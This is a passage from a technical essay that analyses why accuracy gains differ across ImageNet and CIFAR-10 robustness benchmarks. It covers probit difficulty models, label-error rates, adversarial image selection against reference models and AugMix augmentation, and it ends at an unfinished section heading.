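The classifier gains the same amount of skill in every row, but the shifted score gains 1.5 times as many points as the clean score at $v=-1$, fewer points than the clean score at $v=-2$, and almost none at $v=-3$. Scores therefore rise fastest on tests of moderate difficulty. On a very hard test, they rise slowly at first, then faster as they approach 50%.

The last column matters for the stricter measure of progress. With $u=1$, errors always fall by a smaller share on a harder test than on the clean test, because the ratio $\varphi(x)/(1-\Phi(x))$, which governs how fast errors disappear, grows with $x$. The percentage scale can therefore explain a larger gain in points on a harder test, but not a larger percentage drop in errors.

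### How well the difficulty model fits

Recht and colleagues also built a new test set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes. On linear axes, the fitted line had a slope of 1.69 (95% confidence interval 1.63 to 1.76), compared with 1.11 for ImageNetV2. Taken literally, these slopes suggest that as classifiers improved, they gained robustness much faster on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

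The probit scale removes nearly all of that difference. The paper lists seven CIFAR-10 classifiers, with original accuracies from 85.6% to 98.4%, and all of them score between 0.42 and 0.47 probit units lower on the new images, so $u\approx1$ and $v\approx-0.45$. With these values, the local slope on percentage axes is about 1.5 for the weakest of the seven and 2.4 for the strongest. The CIFAR-10 line is steep on those axes because its classifiers score close to 100% on the original test, which leaves few points to gain there. The drop on ImageNetV2 is also nearly constant and, if anything, slightly larger for better classifiers. It is 0.32 units for a classifier with 35.1% original accuracy and 0.36 for the best one, at 82.9%.

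In a second experiment, Recht and colleagues varied the difficulty on purpose. They built three versions of ImageNetV2 from the same pool of pictures, selected by how often Mechanical Turk workers had picked each one as an example of its class. In the version with an average pick rate of 73%, classifiers scored 11.8 points lower on average than on the original validation set. They scored 3.2 points lower at 85% and 2.1 points higher at 93%. A straight line fitted all three versions well, as it should if the pick rate mainly changes the average difficulty.

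Recht and colleagues warn that their model "should not be seen as the true explanation". They chose the normal distribution because it keeps the algebra short, and other curves would also produce straight lines. The model has two more serious problems. It gives each classifier a single skill number, so the better of two classifiers must be better on every test, which the ImageNet-C scores of SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 already contradict. It also treats difficulty as a property of the image alone, but the ImageNetV2 images are harder than the original ones for classifiers and apparently no harder for people. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, trained five people on the 1,000 classes and had them label 1,000 images from each of the two test sets. Each person's accuracy on ImageNetV2 was within a percentage point of their accuracy on ImageNet.

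### How many points the scale accounts for

With $u=1$ as a neutral assumption, the difficulty model estimates how much of a shifted gain the scale alone would produce by adding the clean gain to the earlier shifted score in probit units. An upper limit can also be calculated without any shifted score, because the curve is steepest at 50%, where a tenth of a probit unit equals 4 percentage points.

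| Comparison | Clean gain | Test | Measured gain | Gain expected from the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to ResNeXt-101 | 2.9 points | ImageNet-C | about 11 points | at most 3.9 |
| EfficientNet-L2, without and with Noisy Student | 2.9 points | ImageNet-C | 13.9 points | 5.1 |
| EfficientNet-L2, without and with Noisy Student | 2.9 points | ImageNet-A | 34.1 points | 5.5 |

The percentage scale accounts for essentially all of the extra progress on ImageNetV2 and the new CIFAR-10 test. It accounts for roughly a third of the gain on ImageNet-C and about a sixth on ImageNet-A. But these estimates assume that measured clean accuracy is correct, and the labels used to measure it are often wrong.

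### Wrong labels and several right ones

In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues traced many faults to how workers checked one proposed class at a time. The validation images for "canoe" show only kayaks, although the training images show mostly canoes. "Sunglass" was meant to be a lens for starting fires, but its images show sunglasses, which have their own class. When an expert relabelled four classes from the weasel family, 68% of the validation labels were correct for "mink", 44% for "weasel" and 32% for "polecat". Of the 50 images labelled "black-footed ferret", only one showed that species, and most of the others showed pet ferrets.

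In addition, 797 validation images also occur in the training set, always under a different label. This overlap lowers accuracy, rather than inflating it as overlap normally would, because a classifier that has learned the training label is scored as wrong. Removing these and a few other exact duplicates raises the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet, from 85.6% to 86.6%.

The newest full relabelling found that about 12% of the labels were wrong. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 validation images and drew a box around every immediately noticeable object from the 1,000 classes. In 8.3% of the images, they found ImageNet objects but not the one on the label. Another 3.8% contained nothing from any of the classes. A third of the images had more than one valid label.

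These figures depend a lot on who does the relabelling. Shankar and colleagues reviewed the answers that 72 classifiers gave on 20,000 of the validation images and found multiple valid labels in only 18.2%. Kisel and colleagues compared four earlier studies and found that 57% of the validation images had been checked by more than one study, but the studies gave identical labels for only 33% of the whole validation set. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the labels from Volkov's team with an earlier full relabelling from 2020. Excluding images that the annotators were unsure about, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to Volkov's team and 15.7% according to the 2020 relabelling, but only about 6% are wrong according to both.

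### What label errors do to a score

Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of images with a wrong label and $a$ the accuracy a classifier would have if all labels were right. In the simplest case the classifier is equally good on both kinds of image and never happens to repeat a wrong label. Its measured accuracy is then

$$m=(1-\varepsilon)\,a.$$

A real gain of 10 points is measured as $10(1-\varepsilon)$ points, which is 8.8 if 12% of the labels are wrong. That reduction is too small to explain why scores on corrupted images have risen by several times as many points as clean scores. The more serious effect is that label errors limit measured accuracy $m$ to at most $1-\varepsilon$, or 88% in this example, however good the classifier becomes.

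Yet several classifiers score above 88%. EVA-02, the strongest in the comparison by Volkov and colleagues, reaches 90.7% with the original labels. If 12% of those labels are wrong, EVA-02 must repeat the wrong label on at least 23% of the mislabelled images. The formula therefore needs a second term, with $r$ for the rate at which a classifier repeats wrong labels:

$$m=(1-\varepsilon)\,a+\varepsilon r.$$

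*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, which relabelled 625 of the classes, gives a rough idea of $r$. Among images where the original label was wrong but another ImageNet class was present, EVA-02 predicted the original wrong label about 60% of the time, and GPT-4o, used zero-shot, about 38%. A classifier trained on ImageNet evidently learns its labellers' habits as well as the objects. Some of the agreement may also arise because the original label was right, since the annotators who relabelled the images revised their own labels in about half of the difficult cases where GPT-4o had disagreed with them. At $r=60\%$ the ceiling rises from 88% to 95%, but a classifier can reach 95% only by reproducing labelling mistakes.

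Images with several valid labels have a similar effect. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, calculated how often a perfect classifier would match the original label if it picked at random among the valid ones. For "desktop computer", whose images usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, it would match 29.9% of the time. VGG-16, a network from 2014, matched 60.0% of the time, and the newer Noisy Student matched 71.1%. Both had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use, and Noisy Student had learned this better.

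ImageNet-C reuses the ImageNet validation labels, so it has the same label errors. As long as $r$ stays the same, the factor $1-\varepsilon$ shrinks clean and corrupted gains equally and cancels in their ratio. Label errors therefore cannot make the slope between the two tests steeper on percentage axes.

Label errors can badly distort the share of errors removed. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and classifiers' predictions never match those wrong labels. If a better classifier cuts the real error rate on clean images from 5% to 2.5%, measured error falls from 14.5% to 12.25%, a cut of only 16%. If it also cuts the real error rate on corrupted images from 50% to 25%, measured error there falls from 55% to 32.5%, a cut of 41%. The real error rate halved on both tests, but progress looks much slower on clean images. Label errors also distort slopes on probit axes in this way.

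Label errors account for a larger share of the remaining mistakes as classifiers improve, because classifiers get the correctly labelled images right first. One ResNet-50 gets about a quarter of the validation images wrong, and Guo found that 28% of those were mislabelled. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 of Guo's supervised classifiers get wrong, 61% were mislabelled and another 26% showed several labelled objects.

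Test sets with their own photographs have their own label errors. Volkov and colleagues estimated minimum error rates from images on which two very different models agreed with each other but not with the label. Their estimates are 5.8% for ImageNet-A, 5.6% for ImageNet-Sketch, 4.4% for ImageNetV2, 2.3% for ObjectNet and 1.5% for ImageNet-R. The method assumes that when the two models agree, they are as reliable on these images as on ImageNet's, which is doubtful for pictures chosen because they fool models. But Guo also found label errors in ImageNet-A by having one person label a sample without seeing any model's answers. Of the 140 images the person could decide, 10% had a wrong label (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%).

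### Do corrected labels close the gap?

In the first full relabelling, corrected labels showed less progress on clean images than the original labels did, which suggests that label errors were not hiding progress. Beyer and colleagues collected candidate labels from six image models and had five crowd workers judge the candidates for each of the 24,889 images on which the models did not all agree with the original label. They called the result ReaL, for "reassessed labels", and counted an answer as correct if it matched any label the workers had accepted for the image.

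Among the weaker half of Beyer and colleagues' models, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points on ReaL, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half. From ResNet-50 to Noisy Student, accuracy rose by 12.3 points on the original labels, removing 51% of the errors, and by 7.6 points on ReaL, removing 45%. Part of the recent progress on ImageNet apparently came from models predicting the labellers' choices better. Beyer and colleagues also scored the original labels against ReaL as if they were a classifier's answers, and they got 90.02%, slightly less than Noisy Student's 90.55%.

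Judging by this evidence, clean accuracy gains are smaller with corrected labels, so the gap between clean and shifted gains is larger. But ReaL also has errors, because crowd workers missed some valid labels. When Beyer and colleagues showed people the predictions still marked wrong under ReaL, those people judged many of them correct.

Shankar and colleagues corrected the labels for both ImageNet and ImageNetV2. They then measured multi-label accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if their reviewers had accepted it for that image. Across their 72 classifiers, multi-label accuracy was typically 8.9 percentage points higher than top-1 accuracy and rose almost in a straight line with it. The comparison below uses the 1,000 images from each set that the five people also labelled, so each score is uncertain by about two points either way.

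| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| ResNeXt-101, trained on Instagram pictures | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Points gained | 11.3 | 13.9 |
| Share of errors removed | 72% | 57% |
| Best of the five people on ImageNet | 97.3% | 96.5% |

Scores on the harder test still rise by more points, while a smaller share of its errors is eliminated, as the difficulty model predicts for a moderately harder test with $u$ near 1. Label errors did not cause the faster rise on ImageNetV2. They also don't explain the lower scores there, since every classifier tested scored 5 to 8 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet even with corrected labels.

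### How many real errors remain?

For the best classifiers, the answer depends almost entirely on how many of the remaining errors on clean images are genuine. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined these errors one at a time. They tested ViT-3B, a network with 3 billion parameters and 89.5% top-1 accuracy, on the images that Shankar's team had relabelled. Its multi-label accuracy was 96.3%, which left 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five reviewed them all, sometimes at length. In one case, the panel identified the city from a bridge in the background and confirmed that a yellow car was one of that city's taxis, as the network had predicted.

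The panel found that 298 of the 676 mistakes (44%) were correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the original label, which raised multi-label accuracy to 97.9%. About 40% of the remaining mistakes were "major", meaning obviously wrong to a person who knew the classes. The same review raised the multi-label accuracy of Greedy Soups, a network with 90.9% top-1 accuracy, to 98.6%, above the best human labeller's 97.4% on the updated labels. In a sample of 100 of ViT-3B's mistakes on ImageNetV2, 47 were correct answers or label problems, a share similar to the 44% found in the first set of mistakes.

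By this count, ViT-3B's real error rate is about 2%, while its top-1 error is 10.5%. Other relabellings give very different results. Volkov and colleagues tested EVA-02 on the 20,000 images that Shankar's team had labelled. It scored 96.3% with labels from Shankar's team and 91.2% with labels from Volkov's team, so its error rate on nearly the same images was about 4% or 9%, depending on the annotators.

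Both methods have a known bias. Vasudevan's panel reviewed only the answers that had counted as mistakes, so it never saw pictures where the network had repeated a wrong label, which makes 2% too low. The high value of $r$ for EVA-02 suggests that there are many such pictures. Volkov's annotators avoided this bias by working from scratch, but they were not wildlife experts and had not finished checking their labels when they published, so some of the 9% will turn out to be correct answers. The true figure for the best classifiers is probably between 2% and 9%.

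If label problems cause 8 points of the clean error, as the panel's results imply, Noisy Student removed about 45% of EfficientNet-L2's real errors on clean images, not the 20% calculated from the original labels. ImageNet-C uses the same labels, and subtracting the same 8 points from its error gives 47%, so by the stricter measure ImageNet-C's lead nearly disappears. If label problems cause only 2 points, as the labels from Volkov's team and from ReaL both suggest for Noisy Student, the shares are 23% on clean images and 39% on ImageNet-C, and the lead remains.

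By the same method, with 2 points of label error, the scale and the label errors would together produce about 5.5 of the 13.9 points that Noisy Student gained on ImageNet-C. With 8 points of label error, they would produce about 9. On ImageNet-A, the range is 6 to 10 of the 34.1 points gained, assuming that 8% of its own labels are faulty. So between a third and two thirds of the gain on ImageNet-C can be explained without any special improvement in robustness, but at least 24 of the 34 points on ImageNet-A have some other cause.

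## Why do scores on adversarially selected images jump?

When a test set consists of one model's mistakes, that model scores zero on it, and other models can score higher just because they make different mistakes. Such a test also magnifies real improvements, since it leaves out every image the reference model already gets right. Both effects raise scores on ImageNet-A and can help explain the part of the increase that the percentage scale and label errors don't explain.

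### A worked count

Suppose a reference model correctly classifies 760 of 1,000 images. Researchers make a new test from only the 240 images it got wrong, so the reference model scores 0% on that test.

A second model also gets 760 of the 1,000 images right, including 710 that the reference model got right and 50 that it got wrong. Its score on the new test is 50/240, or 21%, although its accuracy on the whole collection is the same as the reference model's. A third model gets 800 right, 720 from the first group and 80 from the second, and scores 80/240, or 33%.

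The score depends heavily on how far a model's errors coincide with those of the reference model:

| Model | Right among the reference's 760 successes | Right among its 240 failures | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Score on the selected test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 760 | 0 | 76% | 0% |
| Equal, mostly the same errors | 710 | 50 | 76% | 21% |
| Equal, unrelated errors | 578 | 182 | 76% | 76% |
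| Equal, no errors in common | 520 | 240 | 76% | 100% |
| Better, mostly the same errors | 720 | 80 | 80% | 33% |
| Weaker, mostly the same errors | 690 | 10 | 70% | 4% |

Four models with the same overall accuracy score anywhere from 0% to 100% on the test. The ranking also depends on which model is used to select the images. If researchers had used the 80% model instead, the test would consist of its 200 failures. The original reference model classifies 40 of those correctly, so it would score 20%, while the 80% model would score 0%.

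In general, let $r$ be the reference model's accuracy on the whole collection, $a$ another model's accuracy, and $p$ the share of the reference model's successes that the other model also gets right. The other model's score $q$ on the selected test follows from counting its correct answers in both groups:

$$a = rp+(1-r)q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{a-rp}{1-r}.$$

Dividing by $1-r$ magnifies improvements. In the extreme case of nested errors, a weaker model succeeds only where the reference model does, and a stronger model succeeds everywhere the reference model does and on some other images. $q$ is zero for every model up to the reference model's accuracy. Beyond that point, $p=1$ and $q=(a-r)/(1-r)$, which rises by $1/(1-r)$ points for each point of $a$. That is 4.2 points if the reference model's accuracy is 76%, and 10 points if it is 90%.

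ImageNet-A's filter was stricter than the one in this count because it also removed near misses, the pictures that a slightly different network would most easily get right. This is probably why a newly trained ResNet-50 scores only about 2% on ImageNet-A rather than about 21%. The filter kept about 11% of the dragonfly pictures, so a one-point gain in accuracy on all the dragonfly pictures could mean a gain of up to 9 points on the ones it kept.

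Real networks can get the same head start as the second model in the count. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, a transformer, which differs in design from ResNet-50 and treats an image as a sequence of patches. Both had a clean accuracy of 75.75%, but on ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 scored 0.21% and ViT-B/32 scored 9.64%.

### The bend at ResNet-50

In the nested case, accuracy on the selected images should stay flat until a model reaches the reference model's clean accuracy, then rise steeply. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found nearly this pattern across 204 models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Models with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A (0.5%, since the test has 200 classes). Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional point of clean accuracy comes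 with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

Scores from Hendrycks and colleagues are consistent with this. Eight older or smaller networks, from AlexNet to DenseNet-121, all score between 1.1% and 3.0%. ResNets with more layers score higher, with ResNet-101 at 4.7% and ResNet-152 at about 6%.

The figure of 8 points depends on how Taori and colleagues measured clean accuracy, which was on ImageNet validation images from only the 200 classes that ImageNet-A covers. The restriction makes sense because accuracy on all 1,000 classes also depends on telling similar dog breeds apart, which ImageNet-A never tests. But ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on those 200 classes, so each point gained there removes a large share of the remaining errors. The ratio is slightly lower when clean accuracy covers all 1,000 classes. From ResNet-50 to Noisy Student, clean accuracy rose by 12.3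 points and ImageNet-A accuracy by 81.5, or 6.6 points for each clean point. The longer version of the paper repeats the main plots with accuracy on the full validation set, to check that the choice of classes does not skew the results.

### Could the percentage scale produce the bend?

With clean accuracy so close to 100%, the percentage scale alone could produce steep slopes. In the difficulty model with $u=1$, the slope is $\varphi(z+v)/\varphi(z)$. The numerator peaks at 0.399, when shifted accuracy is 50%, so the steepest possible slope is $0.399/\varphi(z)$.

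| Clean accuracy (200 classes) | Steepest possible slope (ImageNet-A accuracy 50%) | Slope when ImageNet-A accuracy is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 98% | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 15.0 | 6.6 |

The scale could therefore produce an eightfold slope among the very best models, those with about 98% clean accuracy or more and middling ImageNet-A scores, but not among models at 95%. The slope it can produce is furthest below eightfold just above ResNet-50, where ImageNet-A scores are still low.

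The full rise from ResNet-50 to Noisy Student is a more demanding test. We can generously assume that clean accuracy on the 200 classes is 90% for ResNet-50 and 99% for Noisy Student, which is the upper end of the clean-accuracy axis in Taori's plot. That gain is 1.04 probit units. Adding it on the probit scale to ResNet-50's 2.2% on ImageNet-A gives an expected score of about 17%, but Noisy Student scored 83.7%.

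Rescaling the axes leads to the same conclusion. Taori and colleagues used the logit scale, which replaces an accuracy $\alpha$ by $\ln(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$ and stretches the regions near 0% and 100% much as the probit scale does. The difficulty model predicts a straight line on probit axes, and that line is nearly straight on logit axes too, so a bend that came only from the percentage scale should disappear. The bend remained, and they had to fit two lines, joined at ResNet-50's accuracy.

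The flat part could also arise because scores cannot fall much below chance. A very hard test would then have a flat stretch for weak models even if nobody had selected its images with a model, and a large $u$ would make the climb steep. But the difficulty of the images would determine where the climb began, and it would have no reason to begin at ResNet-50's accuracy. In the model, a large $u$ means a narrow range of difficulty, which researchers also produce by keeping only the hardest images. In the appendix, Taori and colleagues attribute most of the bend to the filtering, which seems right, but their graph cannot confirm this because they fixed the bend at ResNet-50's accuracy in advance. A better check is to change the reference model and see whether the low scores move with it.

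### What happens when the reference model changes?

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran this experiment on language tests, using each of 18 models in turn as the reference. The tests included deciding whether one sentence follows from another and answering multiple-choice questions that need common sense. They partly trained each reference model on the task and fitted many simple classifiers to its internal representations of the examples. They then removed every test example that enough of these classifiers got right, and repeated the process on what was left. Finally, they scored all 18 models, each trained separately and in full, on the remaining examples.

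Stronger reference models produced harder tests for nearly all models. On one of the sentence tasks, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest reference model. The filtering hurt the reference model most. Every model dropped several places in the ranking when it was its own reference, except the weakest models, which were already at the bottom and did not rise.

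The ranking of the other models also changed with the reference. Some of this is probably noise, because after strong filtering, scores on the two sentence tasks all lay between about 35% and 45%, and a few examples could move a model several places. On the two multiple-choice tasks, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

Phang and colleagues also examined ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large, the target model in the second and third rounds of writing, scored clearly below chance on the pairs from both rounds, so its score is a poor measure of its ability to understand sentences.

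ImageNet-Hard provides a similar comparison for images. Taesiri and colleagues selected pictures that CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP and a strong recent model, could not recognise zero-shot in any of 324 differently zoomed and cropped versions. The pictures came from existing sets, including ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, and from newly made corrupted images. After removing doubtful labels, they had 10,980 images in 1,000 classes.

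| Model | Clean | ImageNet-A (reference: ResNet-50) | ImageNet-Hard (reference: CLIP ViT-L/14) | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 1.8% | 7.3% | 10.1% | 14.2% |
| VGG-16 | 71.4% | 2.7% | 12.0% | 16.8% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0.2% | 14.7% | 22.9% | 36.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 9.6% | 18.5% | 26.8% | 30.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 71.3% | 1.9% | 58.2% | 66.3% |

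ResNet-50 was the reference model for ImageNet-A and CLIP for ImageNet-Hard, and each scores lowest on the test it was used to build, behind AlexNet. These results are weak evidence of which network recognises objects better. The labels may also exaggerate CLIP's disadvantage, because networks trained on ImageNet have learned its labelling conventions, unlike a zero-shot model such as CLIP.

The images in the last two columns, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, were not chosen to fool ResNet-50, so they help show whether a model's lead on ImageNet-A reflects a real advantage or just how that test's images were selected. CLIP beats ResNet-50 by 35 points on ImageNet-Sketch and by 30 on ObjectNet, so much of its lead on ImageNet-A probably reflects better recognition of unusual images. ViT-B/32 beats ResNet-50 by 4 points on ImageNet-Sketch but loses to it by 5 on ObjectNet, so its 9-point lead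 on ImageNet-A is poor evidence of greater robustness.

Models closely related to the reference model also score low, but sharing its architecture is not enough to produce this effect. A version of CLIP ViT-L/14 that takes larger images scored 2.0% on ImageNet-Hard, while OpenCLIP, an independent re-creation of CLIP with the same architecture but different training data, scored 15.6%. On ImageNet-A, the newly trained ResNet-50, which had the same architecture and training images as the reference model, scored 2.17%. AlexNet, which shared only the training images, scored about the same. Training data seems to matter a good deal for which mistakes models share.

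### Shared weaknesses or one model's mistakes?

The best argument for ImageNet-A is that its pictures also fool networks that were not used to select them. If different networks' errors were unrelated, the pictures ResNet-50 got wrong would be about as hard for those networks as the rest of the downloaded pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the pictures reveal weaknesses that many networks share and that ordinary test images had hidden.

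Hendrycks and colleagues also checked whether the images were hard only because they were unfamiliar in a way a network could easily learn. They trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the remaining 20%, where it still scored below 2%. Several training methods meant to improve robustness also made little difference. Training on images with altered textures, which greatly improves results on synthetic corruptions, added 0.13 percentage points. The best method they tried, which pastes parts of one training image into another, reached 7.3%.

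But those experiments all used ResNet-50, a close relative of the reference model, so they measured progress from the lowest point of the bend. Changes to the architecture helped more. Res2Net-50, a modified ResNet-50, scored 14.6%, and its 152-layer version scored 22.4%.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object that such tests reward models for being different from the reference model. A model can rank first by making fewer errors than the reference model or just by making different ones, since the test contains none of the examples that would reveal the new errors. They suggest that a developer could exploit this, for example by pre-training a model only on data that the reference model never saw. They also point out that any imperfect model would score zero on a benchmark made entirely of its own errors.

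There is some evidence that pre-training on different data does not by itself raise a network's ImageNet-A score, at least when the network finishes its training on ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-50 on Places365, a large collection of pictures of scenes, expecting that its errors might overlap less with those of other ImageNet models. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, it scored 1.56%, no better than the ordinary ResNet-50. Pre-training on the fuller ImageNet-21K collection raised the score to 11.4%, but that collection also has about ten times as many images as the usual training set. A different architecture can produce a higher score, as ViT-B/32 shows.

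Hendrycks and colleagues see the filter as a way to remove pictures that a network can solve with simple shortcuts. Bowman and Dahl object that filtering can also remove images that test skills the task requires and the reference model has already mastered. ImageNet-A has no dragonflies that ResNet-50 classified correctly, so a new model that had become worse at ordinary dragonflies would not score lower on it. In the worked count, one model scored 100% on the selected test despite failing on 240 images that the reference model got right. Researchers can catch such cases by also reporting clean accuracy, which they normally do, but this does not remove the head start, as the tie between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 shows.

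Findings from language tests may not fully apply to images. Phang's filter removed examples that simple classifiers could solve, while ImageNet-A kept only pictures that two whole networks failed on by a clear margin. Hendrycks and colleagues note that even weaker models can often solve the filtered language examples, whereas every weaker network they tried failed on ImageNet-A's pictures. Tests in both fields are unfair to the reference model, but the instability in the rest of the ranking is so far better documented for language.

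These objections matter most when a comparison includes the reference model or one similar to it. When two models both differ greatly from the reference, most of the advantage they gain from that difference cancels out. For instance, DINOv3 and Perception Encoder both differ from ResNet-50 in architecture and training data, so selection gives no obvious reason to distrust their order on ImageNet-A, though it still magnifies the gap between their scores. Gains measured from ResNet-50, which make up most of the jump, include both the advantage and the magnification.

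### Do selected tests stay hard?

Taori and colleagues instead conclude from the bend that adversarial selection does not necessarily produce a test that stays harder. The first models failed almost completely on ImageNet-A, but later ones caught up fast. On tests built without adversarial selection, such as ObjectNet, the first models lost less accuracy, but later ones closed the gap slowly. ResNet-50 scored 36.2% on ObjectNet and 0.2% on ImageNet-A. In 2025, Perception Encoder scored higher on ImageNet-A (89.0%) than on ObjectNet (80.2%).

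Many kinds of AI benchmarks now saturate quickly. *Technical Performance*, a 2026 review by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that tests meant to last for years become saturated within months. A short life is a nuisance more than a flaw in principle, and while a test remains hard, it makes improvements easier to detect. Bowman and Dahl oppose adversarial selection but still want benchmarks to be harder or much larger. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but detecting it reliably takes about a hundred times as many test examples. They would accept occasional contests in which people compare how hard it is to find failures in different systems, alongside a conventional benchmark.

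Researchers can keep a selected test hard by choosing images again with a newer reference model, as Taesiri and colleagues did for ImageNet-Hard. The highest score they report on it is 39.0%, from the Noisy Student network, which is less than half that network's ImageNet-A score. None of the 68 OpenCLIP models they tested reached 16%. Networks that take larger images tended to do better. All these scores date from 2023, before SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder and DINOv3, so they don't show how much today's best models could still improve on the test.

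Reselecting images with a single model gives an advantage to every model except that one and similar models. Phang and colleagues suggest combining the choices of several dissimilar reference models, but the result depends on how they are combined. In the worked count, the reference model and the equally accurate second model both fail on 190 images, and each fails alone on another 50. If the test keeps only the 190 shared failures, both score zero and every outside model has an advantage over them. If it keeps all 290 images on which at least one of them fails, each scores 50/290, or 17%, which correctly reflects their equal accuracy. An outside model would still have an advantage, but a smaller one.

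Selection also concentrates label errors, even with more reference models, because an image with a wrong label usually counts as a failure. If 1% of a collection is mislabelled and the reference model fails on 10% of it, including all the mislabelled images, then a tenth of the selected images are mislabelled before any checking. Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern on the two sentence tasks, where five people had labelled each example. The stronger the reference model, the less those people had agreed on the selected examples. For ImageNet-Hard, Taesiri and colleagues asked 41 annotators to check 3,133 suspicious images and removed 2,280 of them, then another 370 from overlapping classes. They estimate that 14.7% of the remaining labels are still wrong.

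## Do higher corruption scores show better generalisation?

ImageNet-C has no reference model, so the selection effects that inflate gains on ImageNet-A cannot inflate gains on ImageNet-C. But its scores can rise for reasons other than a general ability to cope with damaged pictures. A network can lower its mean corruption error (mCE) in three ways:

1. It becomes more accurate overall, so it makes fewer errors even before the images are damaged.
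2. Its developers train it on altered images that resemble the corruptions.
3. Its training data already contain noisy, blurred or compressed pictures.

Researchers have tested whether gains on ImageNet-C carry over to new corruptions. They should if the network has become more accurate overall, but a network that has only learned to handle ImageNet-C's corruptions should lose much of its advantage.

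### How AugMix works

Augmentation means altering training images at random, for example by flipping or cropping them, so that a network sees more variety than the dataset contains. ImageNet-C's rules discourage training on the test corruptions themselves, so developers use other alterations and hope that the benefit carries over. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, introduced one of the best-known methods. It makes each altered image in three steps:

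1. Choose three random chains of one to three simple operations, such as rotating, shifting or posterising (reducing the number of colours).
2. Apply each chain $c_i$ to a copy of the image $x$ and average the results, using random weights $w_i$ that add up to 1.
3. Blend that average with the original image, using another random weight $m$ between 0 and 1.

$$x_{\text{mix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x)$$

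The blending matters because a long chain of operations soon makes a picture unrecognisable. AugMix also makes two altered versions of every image and penalises the network when its predictions for the original and the two versions disagree. If $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the three sets of class probabilities and $M$ is their average, the penalty is proportional to

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\Vert M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\Vert M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\Vert M]\big),$$

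where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Both parts of the method help. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, blended images cut one network's error from 26.9% to 13.1%, and the penalty cut it further to 11.2%.

To keep the test fair, Hendrycks and colleagues left out every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, including changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, and used no noise or blur. AugMix still lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4, which is roughly 10 points of accuracy on corrupted images. (Hendrycks and Dietterich had measured an mCE of 76.7 for a ResNet-50 with the same clean error, so separate training runs can differ by several points.) Clean accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, which on a percentage scale could account for at most 2 points on ImageNet-C, so higher overall accuracy explains little of the gain.

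### Similarity between training alterations and corruptions

AugMix lowered error on all 15 corruptions, with some of the largest drops on contrast and motion blur, although its training images included neither. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) suggest that it improved on motion blur because overlaying slightly shifted copies of a picture produces something that looks much like motion blur. In their small experiment on CIFAR-10, training on overlaid geometric alterations greatly improved accuracy on motion-blurred images, but training on overlaid colour changes did not help.

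To test this idea more widely, they needed a measure of how similar two alterations are. They took a network trained without special augmentation and recorded how an alteration $t$ changed the features in its last hidden layer, averaged over 100 images. Call this average change $f(t)$. The distance between a set of training alterations $A$ and a corruption $c$ is then

$$d(A,c)=\min_{a\in A}\lVert f(a)-\bar f(c)\rVert,$$

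where $\bar f(c)$ is the average over random instances of the corruption. The formula uses the *nearest* training alteration, not the average one, because a network needs only a few relevant examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until impulse noise had almost disappeared from the mixture.

They then trained networks on all 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks usually did better on corruptions that resembled something in their training. Leaving the exact test corruptions out of training therefore does not make the test independent of it.

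### How much of the gain survives on new corruptions?

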